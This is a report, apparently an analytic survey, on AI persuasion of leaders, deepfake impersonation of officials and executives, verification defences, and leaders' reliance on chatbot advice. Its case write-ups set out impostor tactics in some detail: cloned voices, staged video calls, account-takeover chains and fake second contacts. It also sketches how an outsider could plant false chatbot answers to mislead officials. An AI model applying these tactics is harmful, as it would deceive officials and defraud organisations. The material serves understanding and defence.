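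The best evidence so far is about how politicians and officials reason. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) compared serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel with other people on a set of decision tasks. The politicians were prone to common reasoning errors. They were more inclined than the others to keep putting resources into a failing course because they had already invested in it, and to stick to whichever option the researchers had labelled the status quo. The wording of a choice also strongly affected the risks they would take.

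Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed government officials, aid agency staff and researchers, mainly at development bank workshops, to study how they respond to new evidence. The officials expected more from development programmes than the researchers did, and were more certain, although they knew less about the programmes.

Vivalt and Coville compared everyone's reactions with a standard rule for combining an existing belief with a new result:

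*new estimate = old estimate + k × (new result − old estimate)*

*k = uncertainty of the old estimate ÷ (uncertainty of the old estimate + uncertainty of the new result)*

Uncertainty here means variance, the square of the standard deviation. Suppose two officials both expect a training scheme to raise employment by 8 percentage points. One is confident, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the other is unsure, with a standard deviation of 4. Both read a study that puts the effect at 3 points, with a standard error of 2. For the confident official, *k* is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, so that official's estimate falls only to 7. For the unsure one, *k* is 16/(16 + 4), or 0.8, so the other's estimate falls to 4.

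People departed from the rule in two ways. They changed their views more when a result was better than they expected than when it was worse. They also paid too little attention to how precise a result was, so small, noisy studies influenced them more than they should have. Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in these biases between officials and researchers. An outsider promoting a programme could exploit both biases, without saying anything false, by sending an impressive result from a weak study.

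### Why leaders might be harder to persuade

Leaders often have firm views, and the formula implies that confident people should move less. Some of the AI experiments support this. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes an experiment before the 2024 American election in which about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Hackenburg and colleagues found larger shifts on individual policies, where loyalties are probably weaker. But the same chatbot design had larger effects in Canada and Poland, so attachment to a candidate does not always make people hard to persuade.

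People can also become less sure of a firm view without switching sides. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI made people less confident in their opinions for up to 21 days, but found no evidence that AI could make them more confident. If this holds for ministers, an outsider using AI would find it easier to make a minister hesitate over a decision than push harder for it.

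Expertise probably offers some protection, though the evidence is indirect. In the contest with human persuaders, AI led by 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and by 7.0 among those who knew less. These figures compare AI with people and do not measure how far AI moved each group in total. Even the better-informed participants presumably knew much less than an official who has worked on pensions for 15 years.

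Lack of time may protect leaders less than it seems. *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, found that telling the AI to be brief cut its side of the conversation from about 1,230 words to 590 without detectably weakening its effect, though removing the facts did weaken the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues also had people read a 200-word message instead of talking with an AI, and their figures imply that the message moved opinion by about 7 points. A minister could read that in a minute, so getting the message to the minister is likely to be harder than keeping it short.

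Staff make that harder still, because they can check claims and supply the kind of correction that reversed the rise in conspiracy beliefs. But Vivalt and Coville note that senior policymakers may lack time to read research and rely instead on briefings from people like those they surveyed, who showed the same biases as everyone else when updating their beliefs. A persuaded aide can therefore pass on a mistake with more authority than an outsider would have.

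Public commitments should make leaders reluctant to change course. Sheffer and colleagues' results support this, since politicians stuck with past investments and existing policies. The same tendency helps anyone who wants a failing project to continue. Political incentives also limit the effect of good arguments, according to *How to Increase Demand for Evidence in Policymaking* (Pereira and Zelizer, 2026), a survey of 3,521 local politicians. Training raised the politicians' statistical literacy and their willingness to pay for evidence, but the political constraints remained.

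In *How Public Opinion Information Changes Politicians' Opinions and Behavior*, Sevenans (2021) told Belgian members of parliament where the public stood, and they adapted their own opinions, much as ordinary citizens do. False claims of public support might therefore persuade a legislator whom a policy argument would not.

### Why leaders might be easier to persuade

An official who is too sure of a belief will resist a manipulator's arguments against it, just as they will resist good evidence. Overconfidence becomes a weakness when the manipulator agrees with the official. Someone who already expects a programme to succeed, and responds more strongly to good news, has little reason to question a study that favours it.

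Isolation should make persuasion last longer, because fewer people are around to contradict the false claims. None of the experiments tested this directly, but Costello and colleagues' finding that corrections work gives it some support, since a leader who hears from only three people is less likely to be corrected.

There is also little evidence that long contact builds influence. The eight-week experiment found almost no effect from repeated covert argument. But participants in most persuasion experiments talk to a stranger, while handlers and lobbyists build relationships for years because people listen to those they trust. Months of open advice from an AI that has usually been right could have a different effect, but these experiments did not measure it.

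There is most reason to expect strong effects on unfamiliar issues. In the example, the unsure official's view shifted four times as much as the confident one's after both read the same study. Ministers decide many questions on which they have no settled opinion, such as a licensing rule for a chemical they have never heard of. The case of the Brazilian mayors who learned about tax reminder letters suggests that politicians act on new information when a question is obscure and few people oppose the answer. A persuasive briefing would probably have the most effect in a minister's first weeks in a new department, when dozens of such questions are waiting and the minister has no record to defend.

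## How do impostors deceive officials and executives?

An impostor can reach a minister by posing as an allied country's foreign minister or a president's chief of staff, and AI can help imitate that person's voice and face. Software can clone a voice from a short recording, then read typed text aloud in that voice or convert the caller's speech into it as they talk. Other software replaces the caller's face in live video. Politicians and chief executives are easy to copy because hours of their speech are online.

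### Impostors who approached officials

On 19 September 2024, someone claiming to be Dmytro Kuleba, who had just left office as Ukraine's foreign minister, emailed the office of Ben Cardin, chair of the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, to ask for a Zoom call. On the call, the man looked and sounded like Kuleba, but he asked uncharacteristic questions about the coming American election. He also asked whether Cardin supported providing long-range missiles for the war with Russia. Cardin grew suspicious, ended the call and alerted the authorities, according to Stars and Stripes (2024).

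State Department officials told Cardin that he had spoken to a deepfake, according to GZERO Media's *Ben Cardin’s deepfake debacle*. The Senate's security office thought the caller was "likely trying to bait the senator into commenting on a political candidate", Cluley reports in *Deepfake Ukrainian diplomat targeted US senator on Zoom call* (2024). Kuleba said he was 99% sure that Russian pranksters were responsible. If he was right, they probably wanted an embarrassing recording more than a change in American policy.

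In spring 2025, senators, governors and business executives received texts and calls from someone claiming to be Susie Wiles, Donald Trump's chief of staff. Wiles believed that someone had hacked her contact list, because the impostor contacted only high-profile people in her personal phone (Ronald, 2026, *British PM Andy Burnham exchanged messages with someone*). The impostor asked one member of Congress to list people who might be eligible for presidential pardons, and also asked for a cash transfer, according to AlterNet's *Trump's top aide had her phone hacked*. Many recipients had doubts because the messages came from unfamiliar numbers, the language was stiff and ungrammatical, and Wiles could have answered some of the questions about Trump herself. The FBI opened an investigation. The main evidence that the impostor used AI is reports that the voice on some calls sounded like Wiles's.

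A few weeks later, an impostor posed as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. According to a State Department cable that the Washington Post reported in July 2025, the impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. The impostor used the encrypted messaging app Signal, with a display name that looked like Rubio's official email address, and left voicemails for at least two of the targets. According to the cable, AI generated the voice and text, and the impostor was probably seeking information or access to accounts. An official told the Associated Press that the attempts failed and were not very sophisticated. The department warned its embassies, but nobody has explained publicly what exposed the impostor.

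An FBI warning in May 2025 had already described how such campaigns spread. The impostor sends a text or an AI-generated voice message in a senior official's name and builds some rapport. They then suggest moving to another messaging app and send a link that lets them take over the target's account. That account contains other officials' contact details, which the impostor can use to approach them next. An impostor could start with a junior official and work upwards, sending each new message from an account that the recipient trusts.

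Canadian authorities issued a similar warning that June in the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Joint Advisory* (2025). By December, the FBI had traced the activity back to 2023. Some impostors discussed current events, asked about American policy or proposed meetings with high-ranking officials, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FBI Warns of Increase in AI-Generated Impersonations of Senior U.S. Officials* (2025). They also requested personal documents and money.

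Andy Burnham became Britain's prime minister on 20 July 2026. Four weeks later, Politico reported that he had exchanged messages with someone he thought was Wiles. One person briefed on the exchange said it happened after he took office, according to NOTUS's *UK Prime Minister Texted With a Susie Wiles Impersonator*. If so, he would have had little chance to learn how Wiles writes. Burnham became suspicious after a few messages and reported them, and the British embassy in Washington told the White House. He said that the exchange was of "zero consequence" and he never spoke to the impostor by phone, according to the Washington Examiner's *Andy Burnham insists 'zero consequence' from falling for Susie Wiles impersonator* (2026).

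Nobody has established that the impostor in the Burnham case used AI, and a person could easily have typed a few short messages. The sender's identity and purpose are also unknown. The White House denied that anyone had hacked Wiles's devices this time.

### Impostors who approached businesses

Fraudsters who target businesses usually want money, and several have succeeded in getting it. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with people who looked like the chief financial officer and several other colleagues. The call convinced the employee, who made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25 million). The employee discovered the fraud after checking with head office.

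Hong Kong police believed that the fraudsters had downloaded videos of the real people and used AI to add fake voices. The figures on the screen asked the employee for an introduction, gave instructions and then ended the meeting abruptly. They did not otherwise hold a conversation with the employee, which would have been impossible with recorded video.

American prosecutors allege a similar but much larger fraud. In November 2026 they unsealed an indictment accusing three men of stealing about $129 million by impersonating chief executives and lawyers. The men face charges of fraud, identity theft and money laundering, and are awaiting extradition from Spain and the UK. No court has yet tested the allegations.

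According to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), the indictment says the men targeted thousands of companies. They often began by posing as the chief executive in an email to the accounts department, asking for help with a confidential deal. They followed up with a phone or video call, using AI to imitate the chief executive's voice and sometimes face. The fake chief executive told the employee to contact a lawyer at a major firm, who was also an impostor and told the employee where to send the money.

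*Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that one of the accused allegedly kept a handwritten script, titled "Lawyer Call", for persuading employees not to discuss the deal with colleagues. In an October 2024 attempt on a New York investment firm, described in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026), a fake chief executive told an employee to sign a nondisclosure agreement. The employee later authorised a payment of $2.85 million, but the firm's operations department stopped it at the last moment.

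Prosecutors have published little about the technology. Their announcement names no tools and refers to "super intelligence" instead of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026). Imitating the chief executive's voice would have mattered with employees who knew it. Impersonating the lawyer needed less technology, because an employee who had never met the lawyer could not have noticed a wrong voice.

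In a fraud that Singapore's police disclosed in May 2026, impostors posed as politicians to deceive a businessman. Someone claiming to be the secretary to the cabinet sent him a WhatsApp message inviting him to meet the prime minister, Lawrence Wong. The fraudsters asked him to sign a confidentiality agreement, according to Shin Min Daily News' *Scammers impersonate Prime Minister’s Secretary using deepfake technology* (2026).

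On the Zoom call, the businessman saw people who appeared to be Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, the country's president, Canada's foreign minister and representatives of the investment company BlackRock. They discussed the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, and the fake Wong closed the meeting by acknowledging the businessman's attendance. A fake lawyer then contacted him separately and persuaded him to transfer money as emergency funding. He lost at least S$4.9 million (US$3.8 million), according to *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise* (Beltran, 2026).

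The police later obtained footage of the call. The Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) lists three signs that it was fake: the speech did not match the speakers' lips, all the sound came through one account, and the background was distorted around a partly hidden Zoom logo. The police concluded that the fraudsters had laid fake speech over recorded video. A guest might have exposed them by asking the prime minister a question, but few guests would interrupt a briefing by a head of government.

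### What AI adds to an old trick

Impostors fooled leaders long before AI could help them. In October 1995, shortly before Quebec voted on independence, a Montreal radio presenter phoned Queen Elizabeth II and posed as Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien. The Queen knew Chrétien, but she told the caller she would be happy to help if she could. When he asked her to make a broadcast, she wanted to see a draft of the speech first.

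Two Russian hoaxers known as Vovan and Lexus have made a career of such calls. They typically get past a leader's staff by emailing to arrange a conversation, as a real diplomat's aide would. In 2018 they got Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, to spend 18 minutes on the phone with a man he took for Armenia's prime minister, according to The New York Times' *British leader exchanged texts with someone posing as Trump’s chief of staff* (2026). The real prime minister had been in office for only a few weeks, so Johnson had little reason to recognise his voice.

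In 2022, the mayors of several European cities held video calls with someone who looked like Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv. Berlin's government suspected a deepfake. A German television programme matched the footage to a real interview with Klitschko, and the Russian pranksters Vovan and Lexus claimed responsibility. They appear to have re-edited the interview to fit a conversation. Officials have some reason to blame AI, since falling for advanced technology is less embarrassing than falling for an old video. A victim's claim that a call was a deepfake is therefore weak evidence by itself.

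One hoax with no known use of AI changed a state's military readiness. On 28 November 2008, while gunmen were still attacking Mumbai, a caller posing as India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, threatened Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, with military action. Pakistan put its air force on high alert for about a day, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Mukherjee denied making the call. A false belief about India's intentions was enough to make Pakistan act, without the caller having to ask for anything.

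These hoaxes show that a skilled mimic, an unfamiliar voice or a clever edit can be enough to fool a leader. AI removes the need for a mimic's talent and lets a caller imitate people the target knows well. It also makes it practical to fill a meeting with familiar faces, as at Arup, where seeing several colleagues probably reassured the employee more than seeing one would have. An impostor can also try many more targets. The alleged $129 million scheme reached thousands of companies, whereas Vovan and Lexus prepare their calls one at a time.

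Copying a person's voice does not give an impostor that person's knowledge. Cardin noticed that the fake Kuleba asked questions the real one would not have asked, and the fake Wiles asked about things the real Wiles knew. Impostors could reduce such mistakes by using a language model to study a person's public statements and writing style, but this would not reveal what two officials had recently said to each other in private.

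None of the AI cases involving officials is known to have changed a policy. Companies are easier targets because one employee can often send money within minutes, and thieves need only one such mistake. A minister's decision usually passes through lawyers, colleagues and written drafts, which gives someone a chance to check with the real ally. Impostors have a better chance when a leader decides alone and in a hurry. They might also do lasting damage by misreporting an ally's position. If a fake Wiles told a prime minister that Washington would accept a weaker trade deal, the prime minister might change a negotiating plan without mentioning the message.

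### Why the known cases give no success rate

We can't calculate how often impostors succeed, because neither the number of attempts nor the number of successes is available. When the FBI issued its May 2025 warning, it did not immediately answer when asked how many people had received messages, according to *Malicious actors use AI to pose as senior US officials, FBI says* (Vicens, 2025).

Thefts from companies and deceptions of officials also become public for different reasons. Successful thefts tend to be discovered, at least inside the company, because money is missing from its accounts. An official who gives away information may never learn of the deception. The known approaches to officials are therefore mostly ones that somebody recognised as fake, such as the Cardin and Burnham cases, or ones that hoaxers chose to publish. Such approaches could fail far less often than these cases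 suggest. But many officials probably delete obvious fakes without telling anyone, so failures would be missing from the record too.

The $129 million case shows that a fraud could make its organisers rich even if nearly every target saw through it. If the average theft was $2.85 million, the size of the transfer that the New York firm stopped, about 45 thefts would add up to the total. If the men targeted 3,000 companies, that would be a success rate of 1.5%. Both the average theft and the number of targets are guesses.

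### How well people and software spot fakes

People are poor at recognising deepfakes. Diel and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 56 papers and found that people were correct about 56% of the time, not reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing. They did somewhat better with audio than with still images. In a study by Mai and colleagues (2023), 529 people listened to real and artificial speech and identified 73% of the fakes. Hearing examples of fake speech beforehand improved their results only slightly.

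Someone who answers a call from a supposed colleague mainly needs to know whether the caller is that person. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners judged a cloned voice to belong to the real person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was artificial, they correctly identified the clones about 60% of the time. These studies used isolated clips, so an official on a real call might do better by noticing a strange request. But voice cloning has improved since then, and a busy official who expects a call is not listening for signs of a fake.

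Looking for visual flaws helps less as the fakes improve. The FBI lists distorted hands, odd shadows and delays in speech as signs of a fake, but also warns that AI-generated content is often difficult to identify. Police could see flaws in the Singapore video when they replayed it, but the victim saw it only once, while trying to follow a discussion of an international crisis.

Software also struggles to detect deepfakes outside the laboratory. Chandra and colleagues (2025) collected deepfakes that were circulating online in 2024 and tested open-source detectors on them. The detectors scored 45–50% lower than on older test collections, depending on the medium. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic experts. Detectors learn from existing fakes, so their makers have to keep updating them as new methods appear.

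Even a good detector would produce many false alarms, because most calls are genuine. Suppose a minister's office takes 1,000 video calls, one of which is fake, and uses software that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real calls. The software will probably catch the fake, but it will also flag about 50 real callers. After that many false alarms, staff may ignore the next one. The software is more useful if an alarm only prompts staff to check the caller's identity. It would not have helped Burnham, because a text message contains no voice or face to examine.

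### Checking identity another way

A second-channel check confirms a request through a channel already known to be genuine. For example, an aide who receives a text that appears to be from Wiles finds the White House number in the office's own records, calls it and asks whether she sent the text. This works however convincing the fake is, because the impostor does not control that number. The FBI recommends this check and tells people to find the number independently. The number shown on the screen is poor evidence because callers can fake it. In 2008, a Pakistani minister insisted that the threatening call had come from a number at India's foreign ministry.

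Fraudsters often use a second fake contact to support their request. The Arup employee doubted the first message, but the video call seemed to confirm it. In Singapore and in the alleged $129 million scheme, fake lawyers appeared to be an independent second source. Because the fraudsters had arranged these contacts, the targets could not use them to verify who had made the request.

Impostors demand secrecy, which keeps the victim from properly verifying the request. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Fraudsters allegedly used AI to impersonate CEOs* treats urgency and secrecy as warning signs, but genuine mergers and diplomatic talks often involve both. Checking through a second channel doesn't have to break a confidence. An employee who has signed a real nondisclosure agreement can still call the chief executive back about the deal, because the chief executive already knows about it.

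Agreed code words are useful when there is no other way to verify a caller. The FBI suggests that families choose one. Two governments could do the same, but they would have to agree on the word in advance, keep it off phones that might be hacked, and change it after anyone used it on a suspicious call. A question about a private memory can serve the same purpose without preparation. IT Pro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones* recounts how, in 2024, a Ferrari executive exposed a voice clone by asking about a book that the person it imitated had recommended. The question has to be about something neither person has mentioned in public, or a language model may find the answer.

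Official channels let staff identify a caller before connecting them. These channels protect leaders only if leaders use them for nearly everything, so that a message sent another way looks strange. Many politicians text foreign colleagues from personal phones, and the numbers of at least three of Burnham's ministers have appeared online since his exchange with the fake Wiles. James MacCleary, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee to investigate, complaining that officials appeared not to have followed routine precautions.

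No one appears to have run a controlled trial of these checks with senior officials, so the evidence comes from individual cases. At the New York firm, a second department stopped a payment that an employee had approved. Arup's employee also checked with head office, but only after the money had gone. The check therefore has to come before the action, and an office's wider team procedures need to ensure that it does.

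A company can almost always spare a few minutes for a call to verify a request, but a government that fears an attack may think it can't. In 2008, Zardari's staff put the caller through without the usual verification because the situation was so tense, according to Dawn. India and Pakistan already had a hotline between their military operations chiefs, which Pakistan could have used to ask whether India was really threatening war.

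## How much do leaders already rely on AI advice?

A leader who asks a chatbot for advice is already paying attention to it, so it doesn't have to win that attention as an impostor would. Several heads of government and ministers have used chatbots in their work, according to them or people around them. It is much harder to establish whether the answers changed any of their decisions. Leaders can ask a chatbot for a definition, a draft, a second opinion or a forecast, and some of these uses are far more likely to affect a decision than others.

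### Trump, Grok and Venezuela

On 1 October 2026, TIME reported that Elon Musk had secretly met Donald Trump in the Oval Office in December 2025, and that Trump spent hours there asking Musk's chatbot, Grok, about his presidency and legacy. Trump, who was then ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats he said were smuggling drugs, asked how Venezuelans would react if American forces captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. In the passages quoted in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026), Grok answered that Maduro was repressive and deeply unpopular, and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his downfall. US forces seized Maduro in January 2026.

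*House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026) repeats TIME's attribution of the account to an official who was present. The account does not show that Grok's answer changed the decision, and *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (AFP, 2026) notes that no evidence of this has emerged. Trump was already using force against Venezuelan boats, and any adviser could have told him that Maduro was unpopular. Grok also seems to have predicted a reaction rather than recommended an operation, although a TechCrunch headline said that it had "encouraged" Trump to capture Maduro.

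The exchange may have had more effect on Trump's later use of AI. Officials told TIME that after Venezuelans celebrated, he thought Grok was ingenious. But a correct answer to an easy question is weak evidence of skill. Suppose a good forecaster would have predicted celebrations 95% of the time and a poor one 80%. Someone who initially thought Grok was equally likely to be a good or a poor forecaster should now put the chance that it is a good one at 54%.

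On 28 October, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight Committees, wrote to Trump about the report (House Judiciary Democrats, 2026). They objected that he had consulted Grok but not Congress, and warned that unsecured chatbots could expose secrets and that a chatbot's owner could shape its answers. They told Trump to preserve every prompt that he and his staff had submitted in the course of their duties, and the replies, and asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November. The White House did not immediately respond to AFP, but an official told Politico that the administration preserves all records required by law.

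### Are chatbot conversations official records?

Raskin and Garcia's demand is based on the Presidential Records Act, which gives the US government ownership of presidential records. The act defines these as documentary materials that the president, his immediate staff or his advisory offices create or receive while carrying out official duties. A typed question about capturing a foreign president and the reply to it easily fit that definition, while a question about a podcast fits less clearly.

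The Justice Department declared the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional in a memorandum that historians are challenging in court, according to the American Historical Association's *AHA Files Lawsuit to Defend the Presidential Records Act*. In May 2026 a federal judge ordered administration officials to follow the act for the time being and to preserve work-related text messages, including those on Signal, according to *Judge rules Trump White House must comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026) by CREW, a watchdog group that had sued for the order. In October, appeals judges questioned the administration about its argument that the president owns his records, as Hallas (2026) reports in *Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records*. The White House's assurance about "all records required by law" is therefore less informative than it sounds, because the administration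 disputes what the law can require.

Even a clear legal duty to keep records may be hard to carry out. If a president speaks to a chatbot on a visitor's phone, the only transcript may be in the visitor's account. A useful record must also include the model's name and version, and the question as well as the answer, since small changes in a question's wording can change the answer. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, recommends that parliaments label AI-assisted documents with the tool and version, but its guidelines are not binding.

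Even a complete transcript would leave some doubt about where the advice came from. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026) points out that the source a chatbot cites may not be the material that produced its answer. An investigator could check whether the source supports the advice, but would have no informant to ask about what was left out.

### What other leaders have described

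Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has given one of the most detailed accounts of a leader's routine AI use. He told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day using chatbots, particularly Claude, to structure his thoughts. He gives the chatbot loose ideas, asks it to organise them and add two or three more, thinks about the result and responds, usually for four or five rounds.

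The research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch asked Wildberger's ministry for the prompts he had written in his official capacity. The ministry replied that he had not used AI chatbots in his role as minister, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*. Wildberger's account of his chatbot use and the ministry's reply could both be true if he uses chatbots only for private matters, or if the ministry does not count thinking as official work. AlgorithmWatch finds it hard to separate thinking from official work, because a digital minister's thoughts shape what the ministry does. Wildberger also asks the chatbot for new ideas, which goes beyond tidying up his own.

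The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said in a speech that he had tried an AI tool on a bill, the "active pension", which gives a tax break to people who work past retirement age. He called the results astonishing, "even down to specific wording". He did not name the tool or say that any of its wording reached the bill.

Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson told the business newspaper *Dagens industri* in August 2025 that he used AI quite often, if only for a second opinion. He said he asked it what others had done and whether his government should think the complete opposite. This suggests he used it to test ideas he already had. A second opinion can still change a decision, but he gave no example of that happening.

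Peter Kyle's case is unusual because the public can read what he asked ChatGPT as Britain's technology secretary. *New Scientist* used a freedom of information request to obtain seven questions he had asked. They included which podcasts he should appear on, what "digital inclusion" meant, and why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt AI. The first two carry little risk, but a minister who accepted ChatGPT's explanation for slow adoption might choose a policy to match it.

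Albania's government has given AI a more visible role by presenting Diella, an AI system with a human face, as a minister for public procurement. The title suggests that Diella decides rather than advises, but it is not evidence of how much officials defer to Diella's judgements about particular contracts.

These accounts are a poor guide to leaders in general. Wildberger and Kyle held technology posts, so they had reason both to use AI more than their colleagues and to talk about it. Leaders who use it for embarrassing or secret questions have reason not to disclose it. AlgorithmWatch also cites a study by Lithuania's public broadcaster, LRT, as evidence that ministers there use chatbots to structure ideas and organise information.

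### Advice that arrives through staff

Most leaders see far more text from their staff than from a chatbot, and governments have given staff AI tools. Redbox, a tool built for British civil servants, could summarise documents and rewrite material as a note for the cabinet. In summer 2025 it had more than 6,000 users, a little over 1% of the civil service. They sent about 30,000 messages a week, or roughly one per user per working day.

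The government was winding Redbox down by October 2025, partly because Microsoft's Copilot had become freely available to many departments. The Ministry of Justice has arranged ChatGPT accounts for 2,500 civil servants, and the Swiss government has a tool called GovGPT, built on a Meta model. These examples show that officials have access to AI, but not whether they use it to make policy decisions or for routine tasks such as shortening emails.

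A chatbot's advice to one analyst can reach military commanders, as happened in spring 2026. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning a response, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026) in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). The chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Officials discovered the error while the military was preparing to intercept the ship, Raskin and Garcia wrote.

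This is stronger evidence of influence than the Grok report, because people acted on the false information. However, Lillis and Cohen relied on unnamed sources, and nobody can know whether an interception would have led to war. Nothing suggests the error was deliberate. But an outsider who could plant a false answer in an analyst's chatbot could reach commanders the same way, without meeting them.

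Raskin and Garcia also cited a Bloomberg report that attributed an American strike on an Iranian elementary school partly to "overreliance on artificial-intelligence technology". By their account, the strike killed at least 123 children. They said a chatbot might have given faulty advice, but the phrase they quoted could equally refer to targeting software. Neither episode shows that Grok was involved.

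### What researchers have measured

The best measurements are of texts that parliaments publish. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) took 1,400 texts in each of two languages from before 2022, when chatbots were not yet in common use. They had language models summarise each text and write a new version from the summary, then trained a program to tell the machine-written versions from the originals. They ran the program on 4,209 British written statements, which ministers use to make announcements, and 13,565 Swedish motions, which are proposals from members of parliament.

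| Share of texts the program flagged | UK, 2021 | UK, January–April 2026 | Sweden, 2021–22 | Sweden, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text as a whole | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.03% | 6.5% |
| At least one paragraph | 2.4% | 15.5% | 1.0% | 9.4% |

The earliest texts predate ChatGPT, so the flags on them are almost certainly false alarms. If the false alarm rate has stayed the same, about 13% of the recent British statements and 8.5% of the recent Swedish motions contain at least one AI-written paragraph. *Allt fler motioner skrivs med AI* (Delaryd, 2026) puts the Swedish total at around 300 motions in a year. The true numbers could be higher, because the program was trained only on Gemini and GPT text and the researchers left out short motions. None of the texts disclosed AI use.

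A politician whose proposal contains AI-written paragraphs may still have decided the policy without AI, then asked a chatbot to turn three points into a page. But the chatbot has to add supporting arguments to fill that page, and the politician may later use them to defend the proposal.

Surveys cover officials and executives less well. In a survey of 938 public service professionals by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, 22% said they used generative AI (*Generative AI is already widespread in the public sector*, 2024). Many respondents worked in schools, hospitals or social care rather than close to ministers, and use has probably grown a great deal since.

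Figures for executives often come from companies that sell AI. In a 2025 survey of 300 senior American executives for the software company SAP, 44% said they would override a decision they had already planned if AI insights pointed the other way. This figure reflects what they expected to do, not how often they had done it. In 2024 the Abu Dhabi conglomerate International Holding Company made an AI system called Aiden Insight a non-voting observer on its board. The appointment shows a willingness to hear AI advice, but not how often the directors follow it.

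### Did a chatbot design the 2025 tariffs?

In April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs that varied widely from country to country. Observers soon worked out that it had divided the US goods trade deficit with each country by US imports from that country, then halved the result, with a minimum tariff of 10%. The deficit with China was about $295 billion and imports were $439 billion, a ratio of 67%, which gave a tariff of 34%.

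People then asked several chatbots how to fix trade deficits with tariffs and got much the same formula, with warnings that it was too simple. Some concluded that officials had taken the policy from a chatbot. AlgorithmWatch, which recounts the theory, concedes that nobody can prove it.

Officials and chatbots could have arrived at the same tariff formula independently. It is about the simplest calculation that makes a tariff rise with a deficit, and chatbots learned economics from writing that officials could also read. The match is therefore not strong evidence that officials used a chatbot. A dated prompt from the people who drafted the policy could settle the question, but none has become public.

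### Why private use is hard to see

Leaders can use a chatbot on a personal phone and account, where no archivist or colleague will see it. Wildberger's case shows that a government can also define official use so narrowly that an hour or two of chatbot use a day doesn't count. Germany's research ministry gave AlgorithmWatch a similar answer about its minister, Dorothee Bär, and the chancellery missed the deadline to answer a request about Merz.

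Britain released Kyle's seven prompts but rejected later requests for broader lists as "vexatious", a legal ground for refusing unreasonable requests. Governments have some reason to be cautious, since a minister's prompts could reveal a negotiating position or a security worry. But officials could release the number of prompts on each subject without revealing what anyone asked.

Staff can also pass on AI text without marking it. Suvanto and colleagues cite several studies in which readers told machine-written text from human writing no better than chance, so a minister is unlikely to notice. A minister who has never used a chatbot, and truthfully says so, could therefore still base a decision on its advice. Researchers call AI use outside any official framework "shadow use". It can give a false impression of agreement, because three advisers who separately ask the same chatbot the same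 question may give the minister matching recommendations that look like independent judgements.

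## How does an AI adviser sway the person it advises?

An AI adviser can change a decision without anyone intending it. When a minister asks a language model how to cut hospital waiting lists, the reply reflects choices about what to include, what to put first and how to word it, as any briefing paper does. The model may also lean towards whatever the minister already seems to think. Human advisers have leanings too, but a minister usually knows something about their loyalties and blind spots. Researchers have measured several of these effects on executives, doctors and the public, but hardly ever on senior officials.

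### Which options appear

Henry Kissinger joked in his memoirs that officials steer a president toward the present policy by offering nuclear war and surrender as the only alternatives. A language model could produce a lopsided list without any such aim. If a health minister asked how to shorten waiting lists, it might suggest hiring staff, paying private hospitals and opening clinics at weekends, because people write about these options most often. The minister could weigh all three carefully and never think of reducing unnecessary referrals.

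The question a decision-maker asks can narrow the options before the model answers. Trump, for example, reportedly asked Grok only how Venezuelans would react to Maduro's capture. He apparently did not ask about alternatives to a capture or who would govern afterwards, and the passages of TIME's report that Goddard quotes mention neither.

When staff question the AI on a leader's behalf, the leader may not see how the questions narrowed the choice. Roos, in *Skepticism as a daily leadership discipline*, argues that where AI drafts the brief, half the decision is over before senior leaders see it. He was describing a worry he had heard from executives and business school leaders, so "half" is not a measured figure.

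### What the answer leaves out

An AI adviser's omissions are hard to notice because every sentence in its answer may be true. In a study by Charles Wang of Harvard Business School, ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek each assessed about 5,000 listed Chinese companies. ChatGPT's share price forecasts were 12.5% higher than DeepSeek's and it recommended buying more often, but its forecast errors were 13% larger, according to Boing Boing's *Harvard*.

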